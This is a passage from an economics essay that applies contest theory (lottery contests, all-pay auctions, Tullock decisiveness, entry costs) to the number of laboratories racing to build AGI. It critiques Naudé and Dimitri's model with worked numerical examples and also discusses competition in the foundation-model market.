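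They are right that patent protection would greatly raise the return on research. They also say it would raise the number of competing teams, but that again doesn't follow from their model, because a bigger prize raises every team's coefficient and leaves A in front. Weaker patent rights would act like a flat tax. If they halved the value of AGI, A would spend 15 units instead of 40, and the other three teams would still stay out.

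### Where safety comes in

Every formula in the contest model is about how much teams spend and how likely they are to succeed, and none includes a choice about safety. The friendliness score affects the tax a team pays, but no team can choose its score. To get from these results to policy advice, Naudé and Dimitri need a premise from outside the model, which they take mainly from the philosophers Stuart Armstrong and Nick Bostrom and their coauthor Carl Shulman, who argued in 2016 that a race with more teams is more dangerous.

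That premise doesn't help much in choosing between their policies, because neither a second prize nor a flat tax changes the number of active teams. The policies do change spending. The second prize raises A's spending from 40 to 50, while a 50 percent tax lowers it to 15. The tax helps and the prize does harm if more spending mainly makes a dangerous AGI more likely, but the reverse is true if it mainly makes the AGI better designed. Naudé and Dimitri use both ideas, saying that a second prize will improve the quality of research and also make public control more urgent by making AGI more likely.

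Whether either policy reduces the chance of an unsafe AGI depends on the share of AGIs that would be unsafe, which the model doesn't include. Suppose half of the AGIs that A might build would be unsafe, so that the chance of an unsafe AGI is 0.20 without any policy. The second prize raises the chance of AGI to 0.42, so it increases the chance of an unsafe one unless the extra money brings the unsafe share below 48 percent. That would be only a small improvement in safety, but the model gives no reason to expect it. The flat tax of 50 percent lowers the chance of AGI to 0.30, so it reduces the chance of an unsafe one unless the smaller budget pushes the unsafe share above 67 percent, which would be a much larger change.

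A 20 percent tax on AGI and a second prize of 0.2 cancel out exactly for A, which spends 40, as it did at the start. The expected tax revenue of 0.08 pays for the expected prize. The two policies make more sense together if both depend on friendliness. If the government could tell safe systems from unsafe ones, it could buy only the safe ones and tax only the unsafe ones, which would reward safety without speeding up the race.

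Other models include the choice between safety and speed, which this one leaves out. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies a pledge by AI firms to give a large share of any enormous future profits to good causes. The winner keeps only a fraction of its profits, as it does under Naudé and Dimitri's tax. But the paper uses Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, in which each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed, so one can calculate how safe the winner chooses to be. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a more recent model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms can race forever when that risk is low, but not when it is high.

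## The all-pay auction: when the highest spender wins, two teams compete

The calculations so far have used a lottery. In an all-pay auction, where the highest spender always wins, Team B competes most of the time, whereas in Naudé and Dimitri's main model only the strongest team spends anything. Teams C and D stay out under either rule.

To treat the four teams as bidders in an auction, suppose the highest spender gets the only chance to build AGI and succeeds with a probability equal to its ceiling. AGI is worth 100 units of research, so coming first is worth 50 units to A, 40 to B, 30 to C and 20 to D. Each team wants the highest expected profit. Baye and colleagues point out that differences in how much contestants value a prize can also represent differences in ability. For example, if D could do its research at half the cost, the prize would be worth 40 units of D's research, and D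 would be as strong a bidder as B.

### How A and B bid

Fixed budgets aren't stable in an all-pay auction, because the loser would drop out and the winner would then cut its spending. A and B therefore each have to keep their budgets unpredictable.

B never spends more than 40, because it would then lose money even if it won. A can therefore guarantee itself a profit of almost 10 by spending slightly more than 40, so it won't choose any other amount from which it expects to earn less.

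A can make 10 by spending almost nothing only if B stays out one time in five, because a 20 percent chance of a prize worth 50 is worth 10. For A to make 10 by spending a larger amount x, the chance that B spends no more than x must be (10 + x)/50. A's expected prize is then 10 + x, so its profit is 10 whatever it spends.

B sometimes spends nothing and earns nothing, so its other bids must also earn nothing on average, or it would drop the worse option. This happens if A is equally likely to spend any amount between 0 and 40. If B spends x, it then wins a prize worth 40 with probability x/40, so its expected winnings are x, the same as its spending.

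So A always competes and spends 20 on average. B competes 80 percent of the time and also spends 20 on average when it does, so its overall average is 16. Expected total spending is therefore 36. When both compete, they are equally likely to win, so B wins 40 percent of the time and A wins 60 percent.

C would have to beat both A and B. If it spent 30, it would beat A with probability 0.75 and B with probability 0.8, so it would have a 0.6 chance of winning a prize worth 30. Its expected winnings would be 18, less than the 30 it spent. Smaller bids by C also lose money on average, as does any bid by D.

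Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, used this kind of model to explain why few groups take part in contests for political influence and why they spend so little compared with what is at stake. Baye and colleagues credit them with showing that the equilibrium is unique when the top three values all differ.

Oddly, each team's bidding depends on its rival's value and not on its own. If the prize became worth 80 to A, A would bid as before, while B would stay out half the time instead of a fifth. Because B would compete less often, A would win more often, 75 percent of the time, and total spending would fall to 30.

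The result only requires that rivals can't predict a laboratory's budget, so the laboratory need not literally choose it at random. Baye and colleagues note that the all-pay auction can also be read as the limit of many games with some uncertainty or private information. The model fits a secret training run better than a data center whose cost a company announces years ahead. If A could publicly commit to spending just over 40, B would stay out for good, leaving one team in the race. A would have little to gain from the announcement, because its profit would still be about 10.

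### The leader's goal still matters

The change from one active team to two comes partly from the auction's rule and partly from what the teams want. Suppose the teams in the auction, like Naudé and Dimitri's, wanted the highest chance of winning that let them break even. A could then spend 45, win for certain and still make a small profit. B couldn't beat that without a loss, so it would stay out. A would have no reason to cut back, because it wouldn't care about the savings, so its fixed budget would be stable and only one team would be active.

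B has a chance to win the auction because a profit-seeking leader would rather not spend 40 every time. B also had a chance in the lottery when A sought profit and B wanted to win.

### One more team than there are prizes

Siegel extended the result to contests with several identical prizes, in which each contestant chooses a score, such as the quality of its AI system, and those with the highest scores win one prize each. Costs can differ between contestants in almost any way.

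For a contest with m prizes, Siegel ranks the contestants by reach, here the highest score each could choose without making a loss if it were sure to win, and calls the reach of the contestant ranked m + 1 the threshold. A contestant's power is the profit it would make by winning for certain with a score at the threshold. The race between the four teams has one prize, so the threshold is B's reach, 40, and the teams' powers are 10, 0, −10 and −20.

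Siegel proves that every contestant's expected profit equals its power, or zero if its power is negative. This gives A's profit of 10 without working out how the teams randomize. The proof requires that exactly one contestant has a power of zero and that this contestant's costs keep rising right up to the threshold. Siegel calls contests that meet both conditions generic, because a slight change to the numbers can turn any other contest into one that does.

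In a generic contest with m prizes, at most m + 1 contestants take part if, at every score, the contestant at the threshold has lower costs relative to the value of the prize than every weaker contestant. In an ordinary all-pay auction in which everyone values the prize differently, exactly m + 1 take part. If the world had room for two AGI companies, each as profitable as a single winner would be, the threshold would fall to 30 and C would join A and B. If it had room for three such companies, all four teams would compete.

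The number of rivals therefore depends heavily on how many winners the market can support. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, assumes that AI firms are competing for a few dominant positions. If that is right, Siegel's result allows for one more serious rival than there are dominant positions, for reasons unrelated to how hard AGI is.

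The result also holds if, more realistically, a losing team could recover half of what it spent by selling its chips or licensing its software. Siegel shows that expected profits would stay the same, because they don't depend on what losing costs as long as it costs something. A and B would still be the only entrants, but they would tend to spend more. The probability that A spends more than 20 would rise from one-half to two-thirds.

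### When more teams can compete

A weak team may still enter if it can reach low scores at low cost. In one of Siegel's examples, three firms compete for a single monopoly. The third has the highest costs at high scores, but a head start lowers its costs at low scores, and all three take part.

The numbers for A and B show why. A bid of 10 beats both of them 10 percent of the time, since A spends less than 10 with probability 0.25 and B does with probability 0.4. That chance is worth 3 units to C. If C were a small laboratory with a shortcut that let it match 10 units of A's research for 2, it would want to enter, even if it could never afford to match 40. In Siegel's example, the extra firm makes no expected profit, and its entry changes who does the spending but not total spending or the other firms' expected profits.

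A big enough head start has the opposite effect. If matching a firm's starting score would cost its strongest rival the whole value of the prize, nobody invests and the firm with the head start wins. An outsider would see no race even though the prize is valuable.

Ties can also allow more teams to compete. If A, B and C all valued the prize at 50, all three could compete, or C could stay out while A and B competed. Baye and colleagues show that a continuum of equilibria lies between these two cases. In one of them, C stays out half the time and otherwise bids at least 12.5. In every equilibrium, each team's expected profit is zero.

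They also found that more than two teams can compete when several tie for the second-highest valuation of the prize. Some earlier work, including a 1988 model of protectionism, had wrongly allowed only two active contestants. Suppose A values the prize at 50 and B and C both value it at 40. Either challenger may compete alone against A, or both may. The chance that both stay out is always one in five, and A's profit is always 10. Total spending is 36 if only one challenger is active, but falls to about 35 if both are and they behave alike.

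Exact ties are as unlikely here as in the lottery. If B's value were 40 and C's were 39.9, C would stay out.

### Difficulty as a minimum spend

The auction doesn't naturally include Naudé and Dimitri's difficulty parameter, because the highest spender wins however little it spends. But a hard problem might require a minimum amount of spending on research, below which a project achieves nothing. A team could then compete only if its reach were at least that minimum. With a minimum of 45, only A could win without losing money, and above 50 no team could.

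A lower minimum also affects the race. With a minimum of 25, B stays out whenever it would have bid less than 25. A instead raises its own smaller bids to exactly 25, which often wins because B is so often absent.

| Minimum spend | Teams whose reach is high enough | How often B stays out | A's chance of coming first | Expected total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 20% | 60% | 36 |
| 10 | 4 | 40% | 63% | 36 |
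| 25 | 3 | 70% | 76% | 38 |
| 35 | 2 | 90% | 91% | 39 |
| 45 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 45 |
| 55 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0 |

As the minimum rises, B competes less often and eventually not at all. This gives some support to the forecast that difficulty will keep the field small, a forecast that didn't follow from Naudé and Dimitri's own model. But the field only shrinks from two teams to one, so difficulty of this kind can't explain why there would be six laboratories instead of sixty unless there are also several prizes.

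The minimum counts toward a team's bid, unlike an entry cost, which a team must pay before it can compete at all.

### Removing the leader

Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993) pointed out in *Rigging the lobbying process* that a politician who wants to collect as much as possible from lobbyists may do best to exclude the one who values the favor most. Economists call this the exclusion principle. Gale and Stegeman (1994) explain in *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions* that a contestant that is far ahead discourages the others, and they may compete much harder without it.

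If the two strongest contestants value the prize at v and w, with v the larger, expected total spending is

(v + w) × w / (2v)

For A and B this gives 36. Without A, B and C would compete, and the total would fall to 26.25. Removing A would raise spending only if A valued the prize at more than 128, in which case B would stay out more than two-thirds of the time, or if C's value were much closer to B's. With C's value at 38, for instance, removing A would raise the total from 36 to 37.

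A government that shut down the leading laboratory to slow the race could therefore increase spending. But more spending wouldn't make AGI more likely in this version of the race, because spending only determines who gets the chance to build it. With C at 38, the chance that somebody succeeds falls from 0.46 to 0.39 when A leaves, because a team with a lower ceiling takes A's place.

Gale and Stegeman object that the principle depends on the prize always going to the highest bidder. A politician who can write the rules does better by keeping the strongest lobbyist in and handicapping it. If A had to outbid B by just under 10, A would add that amount to every bid and B would bid as before, so total spending would rise to almost 46.

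No one runs the race to AGI as an auction or collects the bids, so the objection is weaker there than in lobbying. The handicap is more interesting as a model of regulation. Suppose a safety rule applied only to A and cost it 9 units without improving its chance of coming first. A would still enter every time and win 60 percent of the time, but it would lose most of its profit. If the rule cost more than 10 units, A would sometimes stay out. A leader with a clear advantage can therefore do some safety work without falling behind, provided it expects to make a profit.

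### Do the teams spend the whole prize?

The best-known result about all-pay auctions is that bidders together spend, on average, exactly what the prize is worth. Baye and colleagues prove this for contests in which two or more teams tie for the highest value placed on the prize, however many teams compete. Their proof covers AI developers only if at least two of them tie in this way over AGI. Two teams that both value the prize at 50 spend 25 each on average, and ten such teams would still spend an average of 50 between them.

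It isn't true when one team is ahead. Together, A and B expect to win prizes worth 46 (A wins 50 six times out of ten, and B wins 40 the other four) and to spend 36. The difference of 10 is A's expected profit. How much they spend depends mostly on how close the second team is to the first. They would spend 47 if B's value were 48, and 14 if it were 20. The total is always below the second-highest value unless the top two tie.

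Spending in a single race can differ widely from these averages. Half the time, two equal teams together spend more than the prize is worth. Even A and B, who together spend 36 on average, spend more than 50 in over a fifth of races. If AI companies spent more in a year than they could hope to earn back, that wouldn't show that they were evenly matched or that they had made a mistake.

Spending can also be wasteful without using up the prize. *The AI investment race* compares investment with the socially efficient level, which is much lower than the value of the prize. Its model, calibrated to company accounts and disclosed deals, puts investment at about 1.5 times the efficient level, rising to around three times where demand responds less to price. A and B spend far too much by that standard, because their 36 units only settle which of them gets to try, and A could have gone first for almost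 nothing.

Fortune (2026) reported on contest modeling by BIS economists in which competition drives up spending and shrinks the AI sector's net surplus (total payoffs minus investment costs). The economists found that this surplus could turn negative in adverse scenarios. In the all-pay auction, a team's expected profit can't fall below zero, because any team can stay out. The teams can therefore lose money overall only through bad luck or because the prize turns out to be worth less than they thought when they bid.

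How far these results apply to AI depends on whether a small lead is decisive. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* treats near-certain victory for the first laboratory to arrive as one extreme. A separate parameter sets how sensitive the prize is to each month's lead, and at lower values a laboratory that arrives slightly late still has a good chance of winning. The auction's prediction of two competitors applies to the extreme case, where C gains nothing by coming close.

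## Profit-seeking teams in a lottery contest: several enter

If all four imaginary teams want profit, three enter the race. A spends about 12 units, B about 7.6 and C about 0.2, while D stays out. This version keeps Naudé and Dimitri's formula for winning and changes only the teams' goal, from the highest chance of success to the highest expected profit. It is also the version in which a harder problem leaves fewer competitors.

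### When the next unit stops paying

A team that spends x while its rivals spend y has an expected profit of

a × x / (b + x + y) − c × x

It keeps buying research until one more unit would add exactly as much to its expected prize as the unit costs:

a × (b + y) / (b + x + y)² = c

Solving this first-order condition for x gives the best response that Naudé and Dimitri worked out for a profit-seeking leader, but here every team follows it.

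For a team that hasn't yet spent anything, the left-hand side is a/(b + y), so its first unit pays only if

a/c > b + y

In the lottery analogy, the pool is the total number of tickets, b + x + y, including the house's. A team is active in equilibrium only if its ceiling divided by its unit cost exceeds the pool. *Asymmetric Contests with General Technologies* (Cornes and Hartley, 2001) calls this ratio the contestant's dropout point. It is 50 for A, 40 for B, 30 for C and 20 for D.

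A team that only wants to win enters under the same condition as a profit-seeking team, when a/c exceeds b + y, because its competition coefficient then exceeds its rivals' spending. B stayed out of Naudé and Dimitri's race because A spent 40 and brought the pool to 50, but A spends a different amount when it seeks profit.

### Why A leaves room for B

With no rivals, a profit-seeking A buys about 12.4 units of research, which makes the pool 22.4. These units return an average of 0.022 each, more than twice their price of 0.01. A stops there because it already holds 55 percent of the tickets, and each new ticket makes the old ones less likely to win. Only 45 percent of a new ticket's value is a gain to A, and 45 percent of 0.022 is about 0.01, which only just covers the price.

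B has no tickets yet, so its first unit doesn't dilute its own chances the way another unit would for A. That first unit returns 0.4/22.4, or about 0.018, even though B is worse at research than A. A newcomer's first unit can therefore be worth buying even when it isn't worth it for the leader to buy one more.

Suppose B responds by spending 7.6 units. A then cuts its spending to about 12.1, which puts the pool just under 30. C's dropout point is 30, so C also enters, spending 0.2 units. D enters only if the pool is below 20, so it stays out, and it would do so even if A were its only rival.

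A also couldn't keep B out by responding differently. At a difficulty of 10, A would have to spend 30 units to keep B out, but a profit-seeking A never wants to spend more than 12.5 units, a quarter of its dropout point, whatever the difficulty and however many rivals it has.

### The equilibrium with four teams

Stein (2002), in *Asymmetric Rent-Seeking with More than Two Contestants*, solved the lottery contest for any number of contestants who differ in ability or in how much they value the prize. Cornes and Hartley found a simpler method. They work out what share of the pool each contestant would want if the pool were a given size, then find the size at which the shares add up to one. This avoids tracking how each contestant responds to every other.

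In Naudé and Dimitri's formula, the share a team wants is 1 minus the pool divided by its dropout point, or nothing if the pool is larger than that. The house's share is b divided by the pool. At a pool of 29.8, A wants 40.4 percent, B 25.5 percent and C 0.6 percent, and the house has the remaining 33.5 percent. A larger pool would make all these shares smaller and a smaller pool would make them larger, so no other size works. (Cornes and Hartley's contests always have a winner. Jensen extended the result to contests with a house.)

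| Team | Dropout point | Spending | Chance of building AGI | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 12.0 | 0.202 | 0.081 |
| B | 40 | 7.6 | 0.102 | 0.026 |
| C | 30 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.00001 |
| D | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The chance that somebody builds AGI is 0.31, compared with the chance A achieves alone of 0.40 when it only wants to win and 0.28 when it wants profit.

C is active, but with a chance of winning of about 1 in 540 it is hardly a serious rival.

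Differences between the teams affect how much they spend as well as who enters. *Heterogeneity of Players and Aggregate Effort in Contests* quotes Stein's finding that variation in how contestants value the prize lowers total spending if the number of active contestants stays the same. At a difficulty of 10, three teams with ceilings of 0.4 would together spend 21.0 units, while A, B and C, whose ceilings average 0.4, would spend 19.8. But the three equal teams would have only a 0.27 chance of producing AGI. A, B and C have a higher chance despite spending less because A, which has the highest ceiling, does most of the research.

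### Harder problems, fewer teams

In the next table, difficulty rises for all four teams and everything else stays the same.

| Difficulty | A spends | B spends | C spends | Pool | Chance that anyone builds AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 9.1 | 3.5 | 26.0 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 0.2 | 29.8 | 0.31 |
| 25 | 9.5 | 2.6 | 0 | 37.2 | 0.16 |
| 35 | 6.8 | 0 | 0 | 41.8 | 0.08 |
| 45 | 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 47.4 | 0.03 |
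| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 0 |

C leaves when difficulty reaches 10.5, B at 32 and A at 50. D never enters, even at zero difficulty, because A, B and C alone would bring the pool to 25.5.

So Naudé and Dimitri's forecast does follow from their formula if the teams want profit, though not from the objective they chose. The column for the pool shows why. When A only wants to win, it cuts its spending by one unit for every unit of added difficulty, so the pool is always 50 and B's prospects never change. Profit-seeking teams cut back by less. When difficulty rises from 10 to 25, for example, their total spending falls by about 7.6 and the pool grows by about 7.4, enough to pass C's dropout point.

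The teams cut their spending by less than difficulty rises, because each new ticket a team buys lowers the value of the tickets it already holds. If they cut spending by the full amount, the pool would stay the same size but each team would hold a smaller share of it, so a new ticket would take less value from the team's existing ones. Another unit of spending would then return more than it cost, and the teams would buy more. The pool must therefore grow as the problem gets harder, and the weakest active team is the first to find it too large to be worth competing in.

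Making AGI harder in the other ways, by halving every team's ceiling or doubling every team's costs, also removes C at a difficulty of 10.

### What if a harder AGI is worth more?

The table holds the value of AGI fixed, which may be unrealistic. An AI system that is very hard to build might also be very hard to copy, so the winner could keep its lead for longer.

If the prize and the difficulty both double, every team doubles its spending, but the same teams enter with the same chances of winning, because both depend only on the ratio of difficulty to the prize. At a difficulty of 25, only two teams enter. The prize would have to grow by a factor of about 2.4 to bring C back, and if it were 2.5 times as large, the three teams would spend about 30, 19 and 0.5. Falling research costs work the same way as a growing prize, so cheaper computing could keep the field from shrinking even as the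 remaining problems got harder.

The forecast that few teams will ever compete therefore holds only if difficulty grows faster than the ratio of the prize to costs. Naudé and Dimitri argue that the prize is enormous, but a larger prize increases the number of entrants.

A larger prize can't bring in everyone, however. It raises all four dropout points in proportion, and D stays out for the same reason as at a difficulty of zero. D would need a ceiling of about 0.26 to enter the easiest version of this race. A larger prize can also make the competitors worse off. *Robust Comparative Statics in Contests* (Gama and Rietzke, 2017) gives an example with equal contestants in which a more valuable prize lowers everyone's expected profit, because their extra spending costs them more than the increase in the prize is worth. This can happen if winning chances become cheaper as a contestant spends more.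 With the four teams' constant costs, a larger prize raises the profits of A and B.

### Closely matched teams

Greater difficulty reduces the number of entrants only because the teams differ. If fifty teams all had A's ceiling of 0.5, all fifty would enter at a difficulty of 10, spending about 0.8 units each. All fifty would still enter at a difficulty of 49, and none would enter at 50.

As the number of profit-seeking teams grows, their total spending approaches 40 and the chance that one of them succeeds approaches 0.40. A single A that only wants to win produces the same figures, because it chooses to spend until it has no expected profit left. Competition pushes the profit-seeking teams toward the same point.

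Cornes and Hartley prove that enough strong teams can also drive out weaker ones. Five teams as good as A would keep B out even at a difficulty of zero, and four would be enough at a difficulty of 10. So "only the most competitive teams will participate" can hold for profit-seekers too, but only if there are several strong teams.

Real laboratories probably fall between these cases, with small differences among them. If there are many teams, with ceilings of 0.50, 0.49, 0.48 and so on, nine enter at a difficulty of 10, six at 25 and four at 40. The model can easily produce Naudé and Dimitri's estimate of half a dozen serious competitors, but it can produce a wide range of other numbers just as easily. The estimate therefore has to come from evidence about how much the laboratories differ.

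### How decisive is spending?

All of this assumes that a team's tickets are proportional to its spending. In Tullock's general formula, a team that spends x gets x^r tickets. *Mixed equilibria in Tullock contests* (Ewerhart, 2014) calls r the decisiveness parameter. When r is infinite, the contest is an all-pay auction. Naudé and Dimitri use an r of 1 but don't argue for that value.

If r is below 1, nobody drops out, because the first small amount of spending has an unlimited return and even D gains by spending something. With an r of 0.5, and with the house's 10 units raised to the same power, the four teams spend about 4.3, 3.0, 1.9 and 0.9. Cornes and Hartley think the assumption of an unlimited first return is economically implausible, and show that a small change to the formula, which makes that return finite, brings back the dropout points. This case therefore does not show that luck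 alone is enough for every laboratory to enter.

If r is above 1, small projects are at a disadvantage, because doubling a team's spending more than doubles its tickets. A team then needs at least (r − 1)/r of the pool to cover its costs, which is one-fifth when r is 1.25, one-third when r is 1.5 and one-half when r is 2. An equilibrium with fixed budgets can therefore have at most five, three or two active teams, respectively.

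The house also takes up part of the pool. With r at 1.5 and difficulty at 10, only A enters, spending about 16.4. B would need a third of the pool, which would cost about 13.4 units for an expected prize of about 13.3. If difficulty were zero, B would enter, and the two teams would spend about 18 and 15. Gama and Rietzke prove a related result for equal contestants. If the ticket price falls steeply enough as a contestant buys more, and there is some chance that nobody wins, there is always an equilibrium in which just one contestant competes.

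Such contests can have several equilibria, and the best team may be absent from some of them. Suppose three teams have ceilings of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.48, r is 1.5 and difficulty is zero. If the second and third teams are already competing, the first does best to stay out, and the model doesn't determine which two of the three will enter. If the first team is the one left out, the claim that "only the most competitive teams" enter is wrong in a different way.

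### From the lottery to the auction

When two equal teams compete for a prize worth 100 and difficulty is zero, the first-order condition has each team spend 25 × r. That is 25 in the ordinary lottery, where r is 1, and 50 when r is 2, which leaves them with no expected profit. If r is 3, each team would spend 75 for an even chance at 100, an average loss of 25. Either team would do better to spend nothing, so this can't be an equilibrium. Baye, Kovenock and De Vries (1994) showed in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* that the teams must randomize, as they do in the auction, and that on average they don't spend more than the prize is worth.

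Ewerhart worked out how the teams randomize their budgets. When r is 3, each team spends 60 about 79 percent of the time and 14 about 14 percent of the time, and otherwise picks from an infinite series of smaller amounts. It never spends 40, which is too little to beat a rival spending 60 and more than it needs to beat one spending 14 or less. Ewerhart calls this a cost of being "halfhearted". As r grows, the teams spread their choices over more of the range, with smaller gaps between the amounts, approaching the auction's even spread. With more than two equal teams, randomizing begins at a lower r, above 1.5 for three teams and 1.33 for four.

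The auction's prediction can hold even when the team that spends most doesn't always win. *Rent seeking and rent dissipation* (Alcalde and Dahm, 2010) studies contests between teams that may value the prize differently. For any r of 2 or more, there is an equilibrium with the same average spending, chances of winning and expected profits as the auction. So when difficulty is zero, A and B would compete and C and D would stay out, even if a team that outspent its rival by 10 percent had only a 55 percent chance of beating it.

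### The same four teams, counted side by side

In this table, difficulty is 10 in every lottery, and the auction has a minimum spend of 10.

| What the teams want | Decisiveness (r) | Active teams |
|---|---|---|
| The highest chance of winning | 1 | A |
| Profit for A, the highest chance for the rest | 1 | A, B |
| Profit | 0.5 | A, B, C, D |
| Profit | 1 | A, B, C |
| Profit | 1.5 | A |
| Profit | Infinite (auction) | A, B |
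| The highest chance of winning | Infinite (auction) | A |

As spending becomes more decisive, the number of entrants drops from four to one and then rises to two. At an r of 1.5, A's budget is high enough to make a small challenge useless, but a rival that spent slightly more than A still wouldn't be sure of beating it. In the auction, the rival would be sure to win by spending slightly more, so any fixed budget below 40 that A could profitably choose gives B a reason to outspend it.

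The number of entrants also depends on the formula for the chance of winning. *The n-player Hirshleifer contest* covers contests in which that chance depends on the difference between the contestants' spending, whereas Tullock's formula uses the ratio. When luck matters a lot or a moderate amount, at most one contestant is active. As spending becomes more decisive, at least two compete and any others eventually drop out. More luck means fewer entrants in these contests because a contestant that spends nothing still has some chance of winning, and so has less reason to spend. This assumption seems a poor fit for AGI, which nobody is likely to build without research, but it may suit a laboratory that could win by making small changes to a system it already has.

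## Entry costs and races that unfold over time

In the contests described so far, a team can enter by buying a single unit of research, and every team sets its budget once, without seeing how the others are doing. A real laboratory has to pay for staff, chips and at least one big training run before it has any chance of winning, and it can watch its rivals pull ahead or fall behind. Both differences can reduce the number of teams, but some of the arguments for why they do so fit AGI much better than others.

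### How many teams can afford to enter

Suppose n equal teams compete for a prize of 100 in a lottery contest with no difficulty. Each wins with probability 1/n and spends 100 × (n − 1)/n² on research, which leaves an expected profit of 100/n². Each team's expected profit is therefore 25 with two teams, 4 with five and 1 with ten.

Fullerton and McAfee (1999), in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, used this kind of contest to study research tournaments, and added a fixed entry cost, which a team can't recover. Teams keep entering as long as the prize divided by n² covers the entry cost, so the number that can enter is

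√(prize / entry cost)

rounded down. A prize of 100 supports five teams if entry costs 4 and two if it costs 25. Because of the square root, entry has to become four times as expensive to halve the field.

Having fewer teams doesn't reduce total spending here. Five teams that each spend 16 on research and 4 on entry spend 100 in total, and so do two teams that each spend 25 on research and 25 on entry.

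An entry cost also supplies a step missing from Naudé and Dimitri's forecast. Without an entry cost, fifty profit-seeking teams as strong as team A all compete at any difficulty below 50. If each must first pay 0.5 percent of AGI's value, seven of them enter at a difficulty of 10, four at 25 and one at 40. A harder problem lowers every team's expected profit, so fewer teams can recover the same entry cost, even if they are all equally strong.

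In the example with four imaginary teams and a difficulty of 10, C expects to earn so little that almost any entry cost keeps it out. B drops out once entry costs about 2.7 percent of the prize, while A could pay up to 15 percent if it were the only entrant. At a cost of 9 percent, though, either A or B could be the only entrant, because whichever entered first would leave too little for the other. Entry costs can therefore protect a weaker team that arrives early. Fullerton and McAfee prove a limit on this protection for their own contest, which has no difficulty parameter. With two entrants, a firm left out can have costs up to a third lower than the weaker entrant's, but with five the gap can't exceed 5 percent.

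Entry costs matter even more in an all-pay auction. B's expected profit from competing is zero, so it can't expect to recover any entry cost. If B can see that A has already paid to enter, it stays out, and A wins while spending almost nothing on research. Fewer teams will pay to enter when they expect harder competition afterwards.

### Rising costs and a rising prize

If the entry cost and the prize both quadruple, the number of teams stays the same. So the rising price of a training run isn't enough to show that fewer teams are competing.

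Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, make this point about foundation models, the large AI models that developers train on vast amounts of data and adapt to many tasks. They write that the number of developers a market of a given size can support is "shrinking fast", but that the market is also growing and it is unclear which effect will be faster. They cite an estimate that spending on computing for frontier systems has roughly tripled every year. If entry costs tripled every year from 4 while the prize stayed at 100, the field would drop from five teams to two after one year and one after two years. If the prize also tripled every year, there would still be five teams.

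### When a bigger prize brings bigger budgets

In the square-root formula, technology alone sets the entry cost. The economist John Sutton argued in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that in some industries the firms themselves raise the cost of competing. He studied food and drink industries in six countries. In a trade like salt, where advertising achieves little, a bigger market can hold more firms. Where advertising wins customers, a bigger market justifies more advertising, and any firm that wants a share has to keep up. The extra revenue then pays for larger advertising budgets instead of supporting more firms. Research can have the same effect if it improves a product and most customers switch to the better one.

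The lottery contest can reproduce this result if r, the decisiveness parameter in Tullock's formula, is high enough. In the table, the entry cost stays at 4 while the prize rises.

| Prize | Teams if r is 1 | Research per team | Teams if r is 1.25 | Research per team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 16 | 3 | 28 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 62 | 4 | 234 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 196 | 4 | 2,344 |

Making the prize a hundred times as large attracts ten times as many teams when r is 1, but only one more team when r is 1.25, and each team's research budget then grows more than eightyfold. At that value of r, a fifth team could never enter, however large the prize, because five teams would together spend the whole prize on research and have nothing left to cover the cost of entry.

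Whether r is above 1 depends partly on how similar the laboratories' research is. *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers 1985) uses the same formula to describe research whose luck is correlated. A small laboratory may find what a large one misses if each is trying something different, but if they are all pursuing the same idea, they will succeed or fail together, and whichever does the most research will succeed first. On Vickers's scale, where 0 means independent luck and 1 means identical luck, an r of 1.25 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.2. In every free-entry version of the model that Vickers tried, more correlation led to fewer firms, each doing more research.

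For today's leading laboratories, r seems fairly high. Korinek and Vipra note that scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve with more computing power, make investment in AI less uncertain. That favors the laboratory with the biggest budget. But r could be much lower if AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet.

### The market for foundation models

Korinek and Vipra divide a developer's costs into three parts. Training the original model is a very large fixed cost. Adapting it to a particular use, such as medical advice, adds a smaller fixed cost for each use. Running the finished model costs relatively little. This cost structure favors large developers, because the cost per user falls as a developer gains users and one expensive model can serve many industries.

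Yet they found fierce competition in the market in September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4 had been well ahead of every other model a year earlier, but 14 companies now had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard where users compare two answers. Going by the ratings, users would prefer OpenAI's best model to Google's about 52 percent of the time, and to the fifth-ranked developer's model 57 percent of the time. Elon Musk's company xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating text by 92 percent in less than 18 months, and many observers thought that prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

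Sales were much more concentrated than capabilities. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, which used OpenAI's models, together had 69 percent of the market for generative AI.

The field may shrink despite this competition, because prices that only just cover running costs leave nothing to pay for training. Some developers must eventually leave unless prices rise or investors keep covering the losses. Korinek and Vipra compare foundation models to the digital platforms of the early 2000s, where a few firms came to dominate after years of entry and heavy losses. They think developers had already begun to react to the rising cost of staying in. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI, Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google made one with Character.ai.

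The comparison with platforms isn't exact, because chatbot users gain little when other people join. But AI may tend toward monopoly for a different reason. A laboratory with a better internal model can use it to do research faster, which could turn a small lead into a large one. One-shot contest models can't include this effect, because competitors choose their effort only once and so can't build on a lead.

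### Races in which nobody falls behind

The first patent-race models can't include it either. Vickers sets out the version that Glenn Loury published in 1979 and Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz in 1980. Each firm chooses and pays for its research effort at the start. More effort raises its chance of making the discovery in any given month, and the losers get nothing. With more firms, each does less research but total research rises, so the discovery comes sooner. Firms enter until their expected profit is zero, so the number of firms depends on costs and the size of the prize, much as in the square-root formula.

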